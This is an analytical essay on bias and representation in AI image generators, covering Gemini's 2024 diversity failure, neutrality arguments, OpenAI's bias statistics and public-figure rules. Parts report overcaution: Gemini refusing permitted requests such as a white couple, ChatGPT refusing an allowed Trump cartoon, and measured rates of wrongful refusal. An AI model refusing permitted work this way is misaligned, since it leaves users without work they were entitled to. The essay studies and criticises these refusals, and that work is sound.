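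No prominent defender tried to justify the refusals. Platformer inferred from Google's first statement that they were "a bug rather than a policy choice" and hoped the company would say so explicitly, which it more or less did the next day. Critics could therefore hold Google to a standard it accepted, which makes the refusals their strongest charge in principle. But the evidence is weak, because most of it is screenshots that users chose to post. A proper test would have sent the same request several hundred times, changing only the race, and compared the refusals. Nobody seems to have published such a test before Google paused the feature.

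### A company imposing its politics

Some critics offered little argument. Elon Musk wrote that Google's image generation had "made their insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all", in a post quoted by The News International's *Elon Musk slams Google's Gemini as 'racist, sexist' amid AI bot wars*. House Republicans shared the New York Post's front page with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer.

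The critics' better case relied on Gemini's written answers. Silver thought they followed "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors", which governs a very left-leaning city. In his New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), Ross Douthat noted that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It also refused to give a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds, yet described cannibalism as having shades of gray. Douthat considered "woke A.I." a technical description, not an insult. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, gave an explanation that Mind Matters (2024) repeated from The Free Press: "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it."

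Defenders could point to Meta and Adobe, whose generators had made similar historical mistakes. They could also say that a company could end up with a slightly left-leaning model without having thought about it. Daniel Gross, an investor whom Thompson interviewed for Stratechery, said that the last material a model sees in training has a large effect on its political preferences. A few words in the instructions for human graders can tilt those preferences, and the tilt compounds if the graders can see one another's results.

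Gross's explanation fits Gemini's text much better than its pictures. The written answers had a clear political slant that Google may not have intended. Google did intend the rule about pictures, but the rule's politics are less clear, because a company might want varied pictures out of conviction, to please customers abroad or to avoid bad headlines. Critics who treated the text and the pictures as one scandal combined the slant of the text with the intent behind the pictures, which made the case look stronger than either half was. Still, Google's motive makes no difference to a user who can't get a picture of an English king.

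### Too much ethics or too little

The most substantial defense came from Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Writing in Time, she defended the field of AI ethics, not Google, and argued that Gemini failed because the company had applied the field's lessons badly.

Mitchell recommends that, before release, developers first list who is likely to use the system and for what, including misuse. They then work out which errors are likely in each context, paying particular attention to errors that affect groups subject to discrimination. Mitchell thought Google had done this last part largely right, since it had foreseen that the model would show too many white people in neutral or positive scenes. But it had skipped the earlier steps. Gemini had no reliable way to distinguish requests for historical pictures from requests for varied ones, or to identify ambiguous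 or malicious requests, so it applied one rule to all of them.

Mitchell offered two reasons. First, Google could easily foresee the publicity from a bias toward white people, because its photo software had already caused a scandal by labelling Black people as gorillas. Second, the people best at anticipating uses, such as social scientists and specialists in how people use computers, usually have less power than engineers. Mitchell called the second reason a guess about Gemini. It is plausible and could apply at Meta and Adobe too. But the argument is hard to test, because any failure can be attributed to badly applied ethics. Mitchell also had a personal stake, since Google had fired Mitchell and the other leader of its ethics team after they warned about similar problems in language models.

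Silver asked how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved something so predictable. Mitchell and Thompson both blamed Google's culture but asked for nearly opposite changes. Mitchell wanted ethics specialists to have more influence over what the company builds and releases. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Google should remove employees who were using its power for a political program and the managers who had let them, up to and including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The public record can't settle this because it doesn't show who approved the rule or whether anyone with authority objected.

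### Five policies, three requests

People who wrote about image generators around this time, including some who weren't mainly criticizing Google, suggested five policies for deciding who appears:

- **Steer toward diversity.** Platformer gave the main reasons, which are that the training data is skewed and that a chatbot with users everywhere rarely knows who is asking.
- **Match real-world statistics.** Baum and Villasenor wanted this for street scenes, though they wanted variety for "a successful person".
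- **Obey the user and add nothing hidden.** Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, came closest to this in March 2025.
- **Leave the model unsteered.** Solana wanted a company to "scrape all the data in the world and tell me the truth".
- **Steer only where the context allows it.** This is Mitchell's view, and Google adopted something like it after the failure.

Three requests show where these policies actually differ:

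| Policy | "a CEO" | "a 1943 German soldier" | "a white family" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward diversity, always | Varied | Varied, and wrong | White |
| Match statistics | Mostly men | White men, with rare exceptions | White |
| Obey the user | No answer | White men, if the date counts as an instruction | White |
| Leave unsteered | Mostly men in many models | Probably white men | White, if the model follows the prompt |
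| Steer by context | Varied | White men | White |

All five policies lead to the same result on race when a user asks for "a white family". To refuse such requests consistently, a generator would also have to refuse "a Black family", which none of these writers proposed. The request still leaves other traits unspecified, such as whether the parents are a man and a woman. Axios also reported complaints that Gemini had drawn gay couples for people who asked for straight ones.

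For a request to draw a German soldier, only steering that ignores context gives a clearly wrong answer. The German army recruited some Indian and Central Asian volunteers, so the correct share of white soldiers is slightly below 100%, but that doesn't justify Gemini's images of a Black man and an Asian woman.

The serious disagreement is about prompts like "a CEO". *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are* (Silk, 2024) reports that women are about ten percent of chief executives at the largest American companies. If a generator matched that share and made four pictures at a time, about 66% of sets would show only men (0.9⁴). If it showed men and women equally often, about 6% would. So a generator that matched the statistics exactly would look biased to most people who tried it once.

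Silk, a philosopher, still sees a reason to steer, because he thinks a young person looking up chief executives should find some who aren't men. But he also gives one of the best arguments against steering. If pictures suggest that women run far more large companies than they do, the public may not realize how few there are, and will be less prepared to criticize the disparity or do anything about it.

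This objection assumes that people learn how common women CEOs are from generated pictures. The usual argument for steering, that skewed pictures spread stereotypes, assumes much the same thing. Someone who accepts the assumption has to weigh the discouraging effect of accurate pictures against the false impression given by encouraging ones, and someone who rejects it has less reason to worry about either. One version of the case for steering doesn't need the assumption, because a girl may know exactly how few women run large companies and still be put off by seeing only men.

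Following the user's instructions doesn't settle the CEO's sex when the user hasn't specified it. Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explained that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm. Willison (2025) quoted with approval Jang's principle that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This is a strong answer to the refusals of February 2024, and a notable one from an AI company. But it concerns what users may ask for, not what they get when they leave a detail unspecified. Platformer's comparison with Photoshop has the same gap. Nobody blames Photoshop for an offensive drawing, but Photoshop doesn't fill in details its user left out, such as a person's sex.

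Under Solana's policy, the company doesn't have to pick a number, but the policy relies on the training data being accurate. The audits suggest it isn't, since Stable Diffusion drew far too few female judges. A developer that wanted to match the statistics would therefore have to steer the model, sometimes heavily. Thompson was as hostile to Gemini's hidden prompt as Solana was, but he conceded in Stratechery that removing it would still make some people unhappy, and that who they were would just be more random.

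Steering by context gives the least objectionable answers to the three requests. But it doesn't determine how many of the CEOs should be women, and someone still has to decide which requests are open-ended enough to steer.

### What "neutral" can mean

"Neutral" could mean that an image generator treats similar requests alike, that its pictures match real-world statistics, or that its developer doesn't intervene. A generator can have one of these properties without the others.

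If Google had varied race in every picture, including those of Nigerians and Chinese kings, it would have treated requests equally but got more of them wrong. An unsteered model can also treat requests unequally, as Stable Diffusion did when it produced a hut in response to a request for an African man's mansion. Such a model would need some intervention to follow the request properly.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares, and the middle of the political spectrum is also a position. Doing nothing tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.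 People with biases also produce the training data and grade the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give biased answers.

Two of the paper's arguments about language models also apply to images. Without steering, a generator tends to draw the kinds of people who appear most often in its training photographs. And even a generator that draws equal numbers of women and men overall must show the CEO in a single picture as one or the other.

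Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The middle column below applies their techniques to pictures:

| Technique | What it could mean for pictures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Drawing no people at all, as Google did during the pause | Useless to anyone who needs a person |
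| Avoidance | Drawing an empty executive office for "a CEO" | Confusing or frustrating |
| Reasonable pluralism | Showing several different CEOs | Someone must decide which versions are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Showing the words the system added | The skewed picture still exists |
| Uniform neutrality | Following the same rule for every user and every race | Ignores what a particular user wants |
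| Reflective neutrality | Adapting the CEO to the user's own outlook | May reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Publishing the system prompt and measured defaults | Reveals a bias without removing it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Letting generators with different defaults compete | Users need to know how they differ |

This scheme is too permissive. Uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality are close to opposites, so if both count, a developer can describe almost any design as an approximation of neutrality. Developers also can't excuse every failure by saying that perfect neutrality is impossible. A company may never find a neutral number of female CEOs to show, but it can still make its model draw "a white family" as readily as "a Black family".

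Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values like tolerance. A policy is neutral in this sense if the reason for it doesn't depend on one way of life being better than another. Showing a range of people because the developer doesn't know who is asking might pass this test, but showing a range because the developer wants to depict a better world probably wouldn't, even though the two policies could produce identical pictures.

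The researchers also tested which techniques four language models already use. GPT-4o came closest to the behavior they wanted, giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. But GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and people who checked a small sample agreed with only 75% of its labels. The researchers favor approximate neutrality, but not on every question. They wanted direct answers about universal human rights, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions.

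### Who should decide

The simplest answer is that the company decides and customers leave if they dislike the result. Thompson wrote that a company has the right to choose its model's viewpoint, and Fisher and colleagues note that recent Supreme Court rulings treat companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. The outcry over Gemini suggests that customers have some power, since Google stopped it from generating images of people within days. But customers can only respond to bias they notice, and the nearly all-white default of a more recent Google model has caused no comparable scandal. Thompson added in Stratechery that a chatbot's single answer can't please everyone, whereas a search engine can satisfy people who disagree by offering many links.

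Thompson, Solana and Brown therefore wanted competing products with different values, so that people could switch if one company's rules offended them. Brown quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared a diverse set of AI assistants to a free and diverse press and argued that it would need open-source models. In 2024, however, people had less choice than the number of products suggested, because Google, Meta and Adobe had all made similar mistakes. Competition can also produce worse defaults. Platformer cited the right-wing platform Gab, which had launched 91 chatbots in about a month with instructions to deny the Holocaust. Even a perfect market would leave out most of the people affected by AI-made pictures, because those who see one, such as a picture of a judge in a newspaper, did not choose the generator.

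Letting each user decide would avoid a single default. Thompson imagined that Google could write a collection of system prompts, publish them all, and select one for each user based on their interests, location and preferences. Platformer expected something similar from chatbots that remember their users. Both recognized that such a system would also satisfy users who want a world with no Black doctors in it. If a user had never expressed a view on the sex of CEOs, the system would have to guess a default from their other interests, which could be harder to notice than one default for everybody.

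Public bodies are at least accountable to people who don't use the product. Brown reported that in 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for its documents on Gemini's content rules, including any on promoting diversity. Montana's attorney general also sought internal documents, after accusing Gemini of "deliberately" giving inaccurate information that matched Google's political preferences. Brown opposed government intervention so early in the technology's development and predicted that politicians would use AI's mistakes to grandstand. Another difficulty, which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin raised in Fortune (2024), is that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. That is a good reason for officials not to decide what share of CEOs in generated images should be women, but it doesn't justify uncertainty about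 who served in the German army.

Mounk argued in The Spectator Australia that AI leans progressive for now because Silicon Valley does, but that later models could just as easily distort reality to suit white supremacists, theocrats, Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. His warning applies to governments as well as companies, so anyone who wants an authority to set the defaults should ask whether they would still want that after their opponents took over.

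Critics have since widened their targets to include the government and universities. In March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Adobe and Stability AI, seeking their communications with the Biden administration. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes an inquiry into whether the government had coerced or colluded with the companies to censor. The inquiry treated the government as a possible source of bias, which weakens the case for letting it correct bias. In September 2026, Mac Ghlionn (2026), in *DEI is trying to take over AI*, accused universities of building diversity politics into the tests used to judge whether AI is fair. The column relies on a report by Defending Education, a campaign group. A university that recommends a test doesn't control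 any developer's image generator, although someone does have to choose which results a fairness test counts as fair.

Critics and defenders came closest to agreeing on disclosure. Solana, who distrusted regulation, thought there might be "something there" in making companies publish every prompt they secretly add to a user's. Thompson wanted his personalized prompts posted openly, and Platformer wanted companies to be frank about their models' biases. Fisher and colleagues proposed a "political nutrition label" listing a system's leanings and their likely sources, though they left open who should write it. They also cited evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias. Disclosure would let users see whether a company had made its images of CEOs more varied, but the images might still affect what users believe about CEOs.

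## OpenAI's image generators since 2025: published bias figures and rules on public figures

In March 2025, OpenAI went some way toward the disclosure that critics and defenders of Gemini had both wanted, by publishing figures on who its new generator drew by default. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares 4o image generation with DALL-E 3, which it replaced in ChatGPT. The company used underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers. All figures are percentages of the people drawn:

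| | Individuals, DALL-E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL-E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
| White | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Light skin | 90 | 59 | 88 | 62 |
| Very dark skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

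The new model drew a wider range of people, mostly because it drew more Black people. Among individuals, their share rose by 19 percentage points, while the share of white people fell by 23. East Asian people became rarer, and the three Asian categories together fell from 7% to 4%, although more than half of the world's people live in Asia. Both models drew too few people with very dark skin to show up in the figures.

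It is surprising that 90% of the people in DALL-E 3's images were white, because in 2023 OpenAI had told ChatGPT to diversify the people in the prompts it wrote. OpenAI may have since dropped that rule. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that Derek Leben got from ChatGPT in December 2023, which gave different ancestries equal probability. A month later the rule was gone. If OpenAI didn't replace it, the 2025 comparison used a version of DALL-E 3 that the company had largely stopped steering, and the original version's results might have been closer to the new model's.

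### What the two measures capture

OpenAI considered the overall shares less useful than two other measures, because overall shares can hide patterns within individual prompts. For example, a generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every builder as a man could still show equal numbers of women and men overall.

The company therefore made 20 pictures for each prompt. It called a prompt's results "heterogeneous" if the 20 pictures included more than one sex, race or skin tone, and counted how many prompts passed. It also calculated Shannon entropy, a measure of evenness that is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups are equally common. For two sexes, where *p* is the share of women, the formula is:

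entropy = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| | Entropy, DALL-E 3 | Entropy, 4o | Heterogeneous prompts, DALL-E 3 | Heterogeneous prompts, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, sex | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Individuals, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Individuals, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |
| Groups, sex | 0.82 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Groups, race | 0.27 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
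| Groups, skin tone | 0.26 | 0.61 | 89% | 100% |

OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.27 for sex, which at first looks wrong. Women made up 21% of the individuals in the new model's images, and a split of 79 to 21 has an entropy of (0.21 × 2.25) + (0.79 × 0.34) = 0.74.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If each of 100 prompts produced women 21% of the time, the average would be 0.74. If 79 of them always produced men and the other 21 always produced women, the overall split would be the same but the average would be 0. The reported 0.27 is closer to the second case, which suggests that many prompts gave nearly one-sided results. This is an inference, since OpenAI didn't publish results for individual prompts.

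By the other measure, only 46% of the prompts for individuals were heterogeneous by sex, so the other 54% gave the same sex in all 20 pictures. If every prompt had given women 21% of the time, fewer than 1% would have shown only one sex (0.79²⁰). The heterogeneous prompts were probably lopsided too. If the single-sex prompts added nothing to the average entropy of 0.27, the rest averaged about 0.59 (0.27 ÷ 0.46), roughly what 17 pictures of one sex and three of the other would give.

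The bar for "heterogeneous" is also very low, because one differing picture out of 20 is enough. A prompt that produces women 5% of the time passes in about 64% of 20-picture runs (1 − 0.95²⁰), and one that produces them 1% of the time passes in 18%. Labelling errors lower the bar further. If OpenAI's labels were wrong about sex 1.87% of the time, as FairFace's were in the test by Huang and colleagues, about 31% of prompts that produced only men would still pass.

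Race varied more within each prompt than sex did. The 2025 model's overall racial mix has an entropy of about 0.53 on a scale with seven categories, and the reported 0.36 within prompts is two-thirds of that. For sex, the proportion is closer to one-third. Someone who asked the model for the same kind of person 20 times would therefore usually have seen more than one race but often only one sex.

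### A measure without a target

OpenAI wrote that its figures don't imply a "single 'correct' or ideal balance" of sex or race. But it also named entropy and heterogeneous outputs as its key measures of progress on gender, and entropy is highest when the groups are equal in size. A developer that kept raising entropy would eventually show women as half of all pediatricians and half of all orthopedic surgeons.

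In 2025 this conflict was still mostly theoretical. A generator whose pictures of doctors were 39% women, like the American profession, would score 0.96 for that prompt. The new model averaged only 0.27, so many prompts would have needed more varied pictures whether the target was to match the workforce, match the population or show equal shares. The targets would conflict only later, once pictures became more varied, or in occupations with a large gender imbalance. Orthopedic surgeons, of whom 7% are women in the United States, would score 0.37 if drawn accurately.

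OpenAI's measures fit its long-term plan less well, which was to make defaults "more localized to any one user's particular location". A user in Tokyo who asked for a doctor would then mostly get Japanese doctors, and the racial entropy of those pictures would fall. To count that as progress, OpenAI would need a separate demographic target for each place. Location is also an imperfect guide to what a user wants, since someone in Tokyo may be making a poster for a hospital in Brazil.

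In the meantime, OpenAI said it would add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. This also steers the model's output, but it adds no words to the prompt that someone could find.

### Accuracy by default, inaccuracy on request

OpenAI also tested for the fault that had embarrassed Google, a connection Willison noticed when the card came out. The company used prompts it thought should produce no variation, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and counted how often the people in the images had the expected traits. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the new model 97%. OpenAI said the new model "saturates" the test, meaning it scores too high for the test to reveal much more.

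The five-point improvement matters more when people make several pictures at once, as they often do. If the score applies to each picture separately, about 28% of DALL-E 3's sets of four would contain an error, compared with 11% for the new model. Some of the remaining errors could be mislabelled faces.

But the test covers only the easiest historical cases, groups that were all white and all male, so a generator can do well on it without accurately depicting who took part in other events. On the more varied events that Wan and colleagues used, DALL-E 3's accuracy on race was only about 65%, even without a diversity instruction.

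The rule applies only when the user hasn't specified a trait. If someone asks for a Black Founding Father, OpenAI expects the model to draw one, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". This is sensible, since a theater company might want that picture, and most of the anger at Gemini was about changes nobody had requested. The drawback is that pictures are often shared online without their prompts, so a viewer can't tell whether a user asked for a Black Founding Father or the generator got the history wrong.

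### What happened to the figures in 2026

OpenAI dropped all of these bias results from the system cards for its 2026 generators. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, include no figures on sex, race or skin tone and no test of historical accuracy. Neither card mentions the omission.

OpenAI had just chosen these tests as its measures of progress when it stopped publishing the results, before they could show whether its models were improving. It may still run the tests privately, and the newer models may do better on them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the company's programming interface. It describes sharper details and better editing but doesn't mention who appears in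 images by default.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an outside study, found that about 96% of the people generated by GPT Image 1.5, a successor to the 2025 model, were white. OpenAI's own earlier figure was 67%. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI's generators got worse, because it could come from the labelling software or the prompts ("a person" isn't the same request as "a doctor"). Publishing results from the same test for each new model would show whether the generators had got worse.

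Outsiders will also struggle to repeat the 2025 comparison. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its cloud service on March 4, 2026. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1, the version of the 2025 model it sold to programmers, on October 23.

The 2026 cards also leave out how often OpenAI's safeguards refused requests that its own rules allowed, which OpenAI reported in 2025. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to provoke bad pictures, the filters alone wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests, and adding the chat model's own refusals raised that to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the combined figure was 0.7%. The 2026 cards count forbidden pictures that got through, so they wouldn't show a fault like Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple.

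### What users can see

Programmers who use OpenAI's image tool can still see how the chat model rewrites their prompts. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the model automatically revises each prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in the "revised_prompt" field, as it did with DALL-E 3. In the documentation's example, the prompt asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the model adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A programmer could also see if the model changed "a doctor" to "a female doctor".

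The documentation is written for programmers, and OpenAI's 2026 launch post and system cards don't describe anything similar for ChatGPT users. Users of Images 2.5 can share the prompt behind a picture, but OpenAI presents this as a way to pass on ideas, not to inspect the system's changes. Asking the chatbot what it did is unreliable, as Popular AI warns.

OpenAI does have a public document about defaults, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the instructions they should follow. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own fixed rules first, followed by its other instructions, instructions from outside developers, instructions from users, and finally "guidelines". Guidelines are defaults that the context can override without the user saying so. For example, if a user asks for a realistic pirate, the model can ignore the guideline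 against swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default the model's "best guess" about what to do when nobody has stated a preference. This is a reasonable way to treat the prompt "a doctor", because the doctor's sex and race become a guess the user can correct rather than a view the company wants to promote. The definition doesn't determine what the guess should be, and the general principles would permit a varied set of doctors, a set matching the local workforce, or the most common kind of doctor.

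The same post argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A user who sees that all 20 doctors are men has no way to tell which it is. OpenAI publishes the Spec's source on GitHub, so outsiders can track changes to it, as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. But the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. The company's summaries of recent revisions, in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention subjects such as teenagers, mental health, memory and human oversight, but not who appears in pictures.

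In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI also promised to be open when it significantly changes a model's behavior, for example through system messages. A hidden instruction to diversify or stop diversifying the people in billions of pictures would seem to count. But OpenAI decides which changes are significant, and it acknowledges in the same document that users may not know such messages exist.

### Politicians and other public figures

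When a request names a real person, the developer has to decide whether to allow the picture. With DALL-E, OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, while still trying to block sexual, hateful and some violent ones, and realistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures who don't want to appear can opt out. OpenAI said the change could help with "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

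In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang argued that people at AI companies overestimate hypothetical harms and undervalue small everyday benefits, such as a joke that makes someone feel better. Jang added that they rarely count what is lost when a tool refuses, because nobody sees the images it would have made. OpenAI also didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let the people who might be depicted choose through an opt-out list.

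Jang also described refusals that were meant to prevent insults but backfired. An earlier version of the model wouldn't make a person's eyes look "more Asian" or make someone heavier, which implied that there was something offensive about being Asian or heavy. Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple had the same effect.

The opt-out drew the most criticism. BGR asked where the list was, how anyone could join it and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before releasing the generator. The Australian university UTS (2025) noted in April that pictures of public figures were already widespread online and suggested that Australian politicians might not know they could opt out. Neither of the 2026 system cards mentions the opt-out.

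The opt-out also fits badly with OpenAI's own defense of satire. Satire is most valuable when its target would rather not appear in it, and a president who opted out could stop every ChatGPT user from caricaturing them. OpenAI refused to decide who is important enough to protect, which let the most important people block images of themselves. It could reduce the problem by letting politicians block realistic pictures but not obvious cartoons.

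BGR rejected the satire argument on different grounds, arguing that people who could draw political cartoons never needed ChatGPT, and that readers recognize a cartoon as a joke, whereas a realistic fake can pass for news. The first point is weaker, since many people with political opinions can't draw. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI also warns that more realistic pictures could allow more convincing political deepfakes (fabricated pictures that look real), and says that such deepfakes break its rules.

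The system didn't always follow the new policy. When GZERO Media asked ChatGPT in spring 2025 for a cartoon of Donald Trump, which the policy allowed, it replied that it couldn't make pictures of real people, "including public figures". The refusal may have come from the chat model, which had increased the number of incorrect refusals in OpenAI's tests, or Trump could conceivably have opted out, but a user had no way to tell.

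### Midjourney's block and Grok's permissiveness

Midjourney, another image generator, chose a much simpler rule. In March 2024, several months before the US presidential election, it blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The rule was easy to understand and covered both parties' likely candidates, but it stopped harmless jokes as well as forgeries. A list of names also goes out of date. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate that summer, a list that still named only Biden and Trump would have protected Trump but not his opponent.

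xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to the other extreme. When its chatbot Grok began making pictures on X in August 2024, users quickly produced realistic pictures of politicians in situations that most competitors would have blocked. The Decoder suggested in 2025 that xAI's looser rules might push OpenAI to loosen its own.

Some people thought this was the right direction, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who took "a firm stand against the Fun Police" in *Fun with GPT-4o image generation*. He accepted that deepfakes can hurt people, but argued that good tools for making them had been available for two years and had done minimal harm.

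That argument looked much weaker after January 2026, when X users used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Authorities in several countries opened investigations. Similar tools already existed, but Grok was built into a large social network, where a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request and publish the result there.

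The scandal is strong evidence against letting users make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, but weaker evidence against letting them make political cartoons, because most of the known victims were not politicians and the harm had nothing to do with satire. OpenAI's 2025 policy already prohibited sexual deepfakes, and Jang's principle of focusing on real-world harm would cover them. But the scandal shows the limits of an opt-out, because a woman whose photograph a stranger has uploaded can't object in advance, and by the time she finds the picture, other people have seen it.

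### Whether the rules treat both parties alike

A rule about politicians can look neutral and still favor one party. The most direct check would be to send the same requests many times, changing only the politician's name, and compare how often the system refuses and how flattering the pictures are. The politicians would need to be about equally famous, because a generator draws a president more easily than an obscure senator.

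OpenAI's system cards don't contain such a test. OpenAI did report results for "political" prompts designed to break its rules, but didn't divide them by party:

| Model | Forbidden political pictures that got through |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 1.06% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 0.71% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 0.35% |

The percentages are consistent with three, two and one failures on a set of 282 prompts, although OpenAI didn't publish the count. Those failures are too few to compare by party, and OpenAI found no statistically clear difference between the models. The test also can't detect the more likely form of bias, in which a system allows jokes about one party's leaders but refuses the same jokes about the other's. GZERO Media's failed request for a cartoon of Trump can't establish this bias either, because it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have drawn a Democrat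 that day.

OpenAI lists "religious satire" in a footnote among the things its safeguards should protect against. The phrase may refer only to satire that breaks another rule, such as the one against hateful imagery. If it covers satire of religion in general, OpenAI has become stricter about such satire since 2025, and the change could affect some political jokes more than others.

The opt-out could produce unequal treatment even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. If only one party's leaders opted out, ChatGPT would refuse to caricature them but would still caricature the other party's leaders. Users would probably blame OpenAI's politics. OpenAI could respond by publishing the names of people who have opted out, or at least by having ChatGPT say when a refusal is due to an opt-out.

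## Studies that ask users and depicted groups what they want

Google said it designed Gemini's pictures to reflect its users around the world, and Gemini's critics said users wanted accurate pictures. Neither cited much research on what people prefer. Researchers have put the question to some ordinary users and some of the people whom image models depict badly, and the two groups don't always want the same thing.

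### South Asian participants

Google researchers published one of the earliest detailed studies eight months before the Gemini failure. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Participants described good and bad depictions of their cultures in a first discussion, then suggested things to test. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts for four image models. In a second discussion, each participant judged four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

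Many complaints were about what the models left out. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso but not the Pakistani painters Gulgee and Sadequain. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi story about two lovers, produced a man dressed like a king and no woman.

When South Asia did appear, participants often saw stereotypes. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" gave one Pakistani participant an image of a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and none of the city's markets or old woodwork. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore traditional dress, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. Participants objected to seeing a headscarf on every Muslim woman, though not to the headscarf itself.

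Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants complained that the models treated "South Asian" as Indian, which came up less in the Indian groups. An academic who is Dalit, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, pointed out that the models associated Dalit life with dirt and hardship, which participants from other castes didn't mention. One Indian participant hoped that AI would draw attention to neglected folk art, but another feared that mass-produced copies would make its artists even more obscure. A Pakistani participant wondered whether "it's better to just opt out".

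These answers show a weakness in diversity interventions that add a word to the prompt. If a developer changes "a doctor" to "a South Asian doctor", an audit will count the result as more diverse, but a Bangladeshi user may just see another Indian. One participant said the aim should be respect, not "tokenistic representation", which an added label can easily produce.

The study can't show how common these views are. All the participants spoke English, nearly half were academics, and the researchers chose which pictures they saw.

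### Disabled people and the people who make pictures of them

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that the models reduced each disability to a stock figure. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the complaints that the people looked sad, lonely or incapable, and that the pictures often emphasized the equipment over the person using it. A larger test in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) found a wheelchair in nearly all of one model's pictures of "a person with a disability".

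Some participants in the focus groups thought a picture of a person with depression could reasonably show sadness, while others thought that would turn the condition into a caricature. The participants' suggestions included showing several different pictures for each request and showing the prompt alongside them.

The people who request such pictures may want something else. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 103 Americans, about a third of them disabled, to imagine preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. Each person rated ten DALL-E 3 pictures twice. Before the second rating, some read a page about common stereotypes, some got an AI's comments on each picture, some got both and some got neither.

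The page reduced participants' willingness to use stereotyped pictures by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The AI's comments had no reliable effect overall, although participants went along with incorrect comments about half the time. Many participants wanted the person in the picture to "look disabled", and some accepted stereotypes to get that. One complained that a man with epilepsy looked "strong and confident", as if nothing were wrong with him.

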